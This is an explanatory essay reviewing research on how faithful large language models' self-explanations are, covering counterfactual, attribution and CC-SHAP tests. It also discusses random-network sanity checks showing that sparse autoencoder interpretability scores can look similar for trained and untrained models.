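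A chatbot can explain its own answers, and anyone who can send it text can check whether its later answers fit the explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested three kinds of explanation:

- For a counterfactual, the model edits the text so that its answer would change. The explanation passes if the answer does change.
- For a feature attribution, the model lists the words without which nobody could answer. The researchers replace those words with a redaction marker, and the explanation passes if the model now answers "unknown".
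- For a redaction, the model blanks out the important words itself, and the same rule applies.

The first answer, the explanation and the second answer each come from a separate conversation. Otherwise the model might change its answer only because the earlier request was still in its context. The researchers also discarded examples that the model had classified wrongly. If it had called a positive review negative, it could meet a request to make the review negative without editing anything.

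Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, two sets of questions about stories, and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. No kind of explanation was reliable across all models and tasks. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, while its feature attributions were faithful only for the sentence pairs and the simpler set of story questions. For film reviews, Mistral was by far the best at listing important words, and the larger Falcon model was generally best at redaction. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2, so poor phrasing probably doesn't explain its failures. However, they caution that a failure does not prove a model incapable of explaining itself, since another prompt might work.

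A model can also pass a consistency test without showing which words mattered to its answer. In one example, Llama 2 classified a review of a film about Ned Kelly as negative. Asked to make the review positive with as few edits as possible, it replaced nearly all of the text with praise. It then classified the new version as positive, so the explanation counted as faithful. A model could likewise pass the redaction test by blanking out the entire text, although the researchers did not see this happen. Redacting the same number of random words would be a useful control.

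*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures the size of the edits separately. Larger models changed their own answers more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success, and the edited texts stayed close in meaning to the originals. Their edits also overlapped more with the words people consider important, which is evidence of plausibility. Writing skill is a simpler explanation for the success rate than self-knowledge, since a capable writer can turn a negative review into one that any competent reader would call positive. If edits written by a different model changed the answer just as often, the success rate would have little to do with the model's access to its own reasons.

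Developers can also train models to pass these tests. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the same three kinds of explanation and relies mainly on the same checks. Madsen and colleagues had suggested training on one kind of explanation and testing on the others, which would make it harder for a model to succeed by learning a trick specific to one check.

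### Consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these do not measure faithfulness because they compare only a model's outputs, not the process that produced them. A model could produce its answer through one internal process and a matching explanation through another, perhaps with no shared parameters. Self-consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

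They ran existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task, to see whether the tests at least agree with each other. These are some of the results for e-SNLI, where the model has to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first four rows give the percentage of examples that passed.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B chat | Mistral 7B chat | GPT-2 |
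|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert words; if they change the answer, the explanation should mention them | 65 | 47 | 60 | 58 |
| Suggest an answer; if it sways the model, the explanation should mention it | 1 | 35 | 47 | 100 |
| Add a mistake to the written reasoning; the answer should change | 58 | 38 | 26 | 0 |
| Reword the written reasoning; the answer should stay the same | 47 | 54 | 59 | 100 |
| CC-SHAP (from −1 to 1) | −0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

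GPT-2, an old and weak model, hardly reacts to edits, so it gets the top score on tests that reward a constant answer and zero on a test that rewards a change. This disagreement supports Parcalabescu and Frank's claim that the tests measure different things, but some of them may still measure faithfulness. Several models also did poorly on the task. Llama 2 7B was right 23 per cent of the time, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

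CC-SHAP, their own measure, compares the parts of the input that influence the answer with the parts that influence the explanation. It estimates a Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for the effect of each input token $j$ on each output token $t$, rescales the values so that their sizes add up to 1, and averages them over the $T$ tokens of the output:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \text{CC-SHAP} = \cos\big(c^{\text{answer}},\, c^{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

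Suppose the words "not", "good" and "film" contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. If they matched, it would be 1.

Most of the real scores were close to zero. Chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tended to score higher than the base versions, and scores showed no clear trend with model size. The highest score across e-SNLI and two other tasks was 0.35, for GPT-2 on a task where it did no better than guessing.

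Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, though they consider it a step closer to the model's workings. It depends on Shapley values, which are themselves an attribution method and are only roughly estimated here. The average also gives equal weight to every word of the explanation, including words like "because" and "the" that give no reasons. A low score could therefore result from the way the model builds a sentence.

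Madsen and colleagues knew of this argument but still called their checks a measure of faithfulness. They suggest that if a model imitates people well enough at both answering and explaining, its explanations will be self-consistent "and thus faithful". Parcalabescu and Frank replied by listing this work among newer studies that still measure only self-consistency.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of claim an explanation makes. A second query directly tests a claim about behaviour, such as "I would say yes if the applicant had a computer science degree". It supports a claim about a cause, such as "I said no because of the biology degree", only indirectly, especially if the edit changed other things too.

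One way forward is to examine the model's internal activations. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into candidate concepts. It looks for concepts that are active both when the model predicts an answer and when it writes out its reasoning. It also switches off the concepts that drive the answer. Restoring only the shared concepts largely reproduced the original answer. This is closer to the evidence that Parcalabescu and Frank want, if the autoencoder's concepts are ones the model actually uses.

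### Sensible concepts from random networks

Randomisation tests are well suited to checking such tools because they don't require deleting words. They already work for attribution maps on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that their maps for the language model BERT changed when they randomised its weights, and were clearly different after they trained it on shuffled labels.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates the activations $x$ at one layer of a model by a sum of a few directions from a long list:

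$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ should represent one concept, and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero for any given token. An SAE may have tens of thousands of these units, called latents, so researchers use a language model to describe each one from the texts that activate it most. The automatic interpretability score measures how well a language model, in a separate query, can predict from the description where the latent is active.

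*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, interpretability scores and measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were similar for the trained and random models. The gap between the two was wider for smaller models. In a control that gave each word a new random code each time it appeared, the interpretability scores fell to about chance.

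This differs from the randomisation test for attribution maps, which compares two maps of the same image. Heap and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each network and compared average scores. The scores failed as evidence of learning, but the latents themselves could still be quite different between the networks.

Random networks can give good scores because they preserve patterns in the text. If the input is a sum of a few directions, $x = \sum_j z_j f_j$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

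$$Wx = \sum_j z_j\,(W f_j)$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same strengths. An SAE can find a direction for the word "span" in this output although the network has learned nothing about the word. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether these preserve the sparse structure or add to it.

Defenders of SAEs mostly accepted the result but blamed the score. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to describe, and that random networks still produce them. Another cites a control experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a small model with random weights. The researchers found many single-token latents and could not make much sense of the rest.

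Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, while in random models it tended to stay lower. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not prove that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

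Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed the directions $d_j$ at random values, and another fixed the weights that decide when each latent is active. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. Each row uses one type of SAE, but the type and settings differ between rows.

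| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Frozen directions | Frozen activation weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Finding a concept with one latent (guessing gives 0.50) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

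Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. This is most true of the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. In this model's 2,304-dimensional activation space, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, so training can still change it considerably. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. They did well at finding concepts, probably because some of the 73,728 latents will match a concept by chance.

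An experiment with known answers gave more worrying results for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 directions, some common but most rare. Four types of SAE each reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

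Another check is whether an SAE finds the same concepts when retrained from a different random start. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30 per cent of the latents recurred in one large SAE for Llama 3 8B. Recurrence can still reveal a difference that interpretability scores do not show. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), SAEs for a random GPT-2 also got high interpretability scores, but their latents did not recur. Recurrence needs its own random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when computing power was limited, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between directions from different runs was within 1.5 per cent of the level expected by chance.

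The problem extends beyond SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that attribution maps, SAEs and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

Some newer tools do much better on this kind of test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in a model's raw dimensions, without training an SAE, and repeats the search on randomly initialised versions of three models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the average detection score fell from 0.801 in the trained model to 0.608 in the random one for Qwen, from 0.763 to 0.603 for Gemma and from 0.844 to 0.679 for Mistral. None of the 175 target concepts passed the detection threshold in the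 random Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in the random Mistral model. The researchers attribute the remaining signal to similarities between the codes for related words, which are present even when the weights are random.
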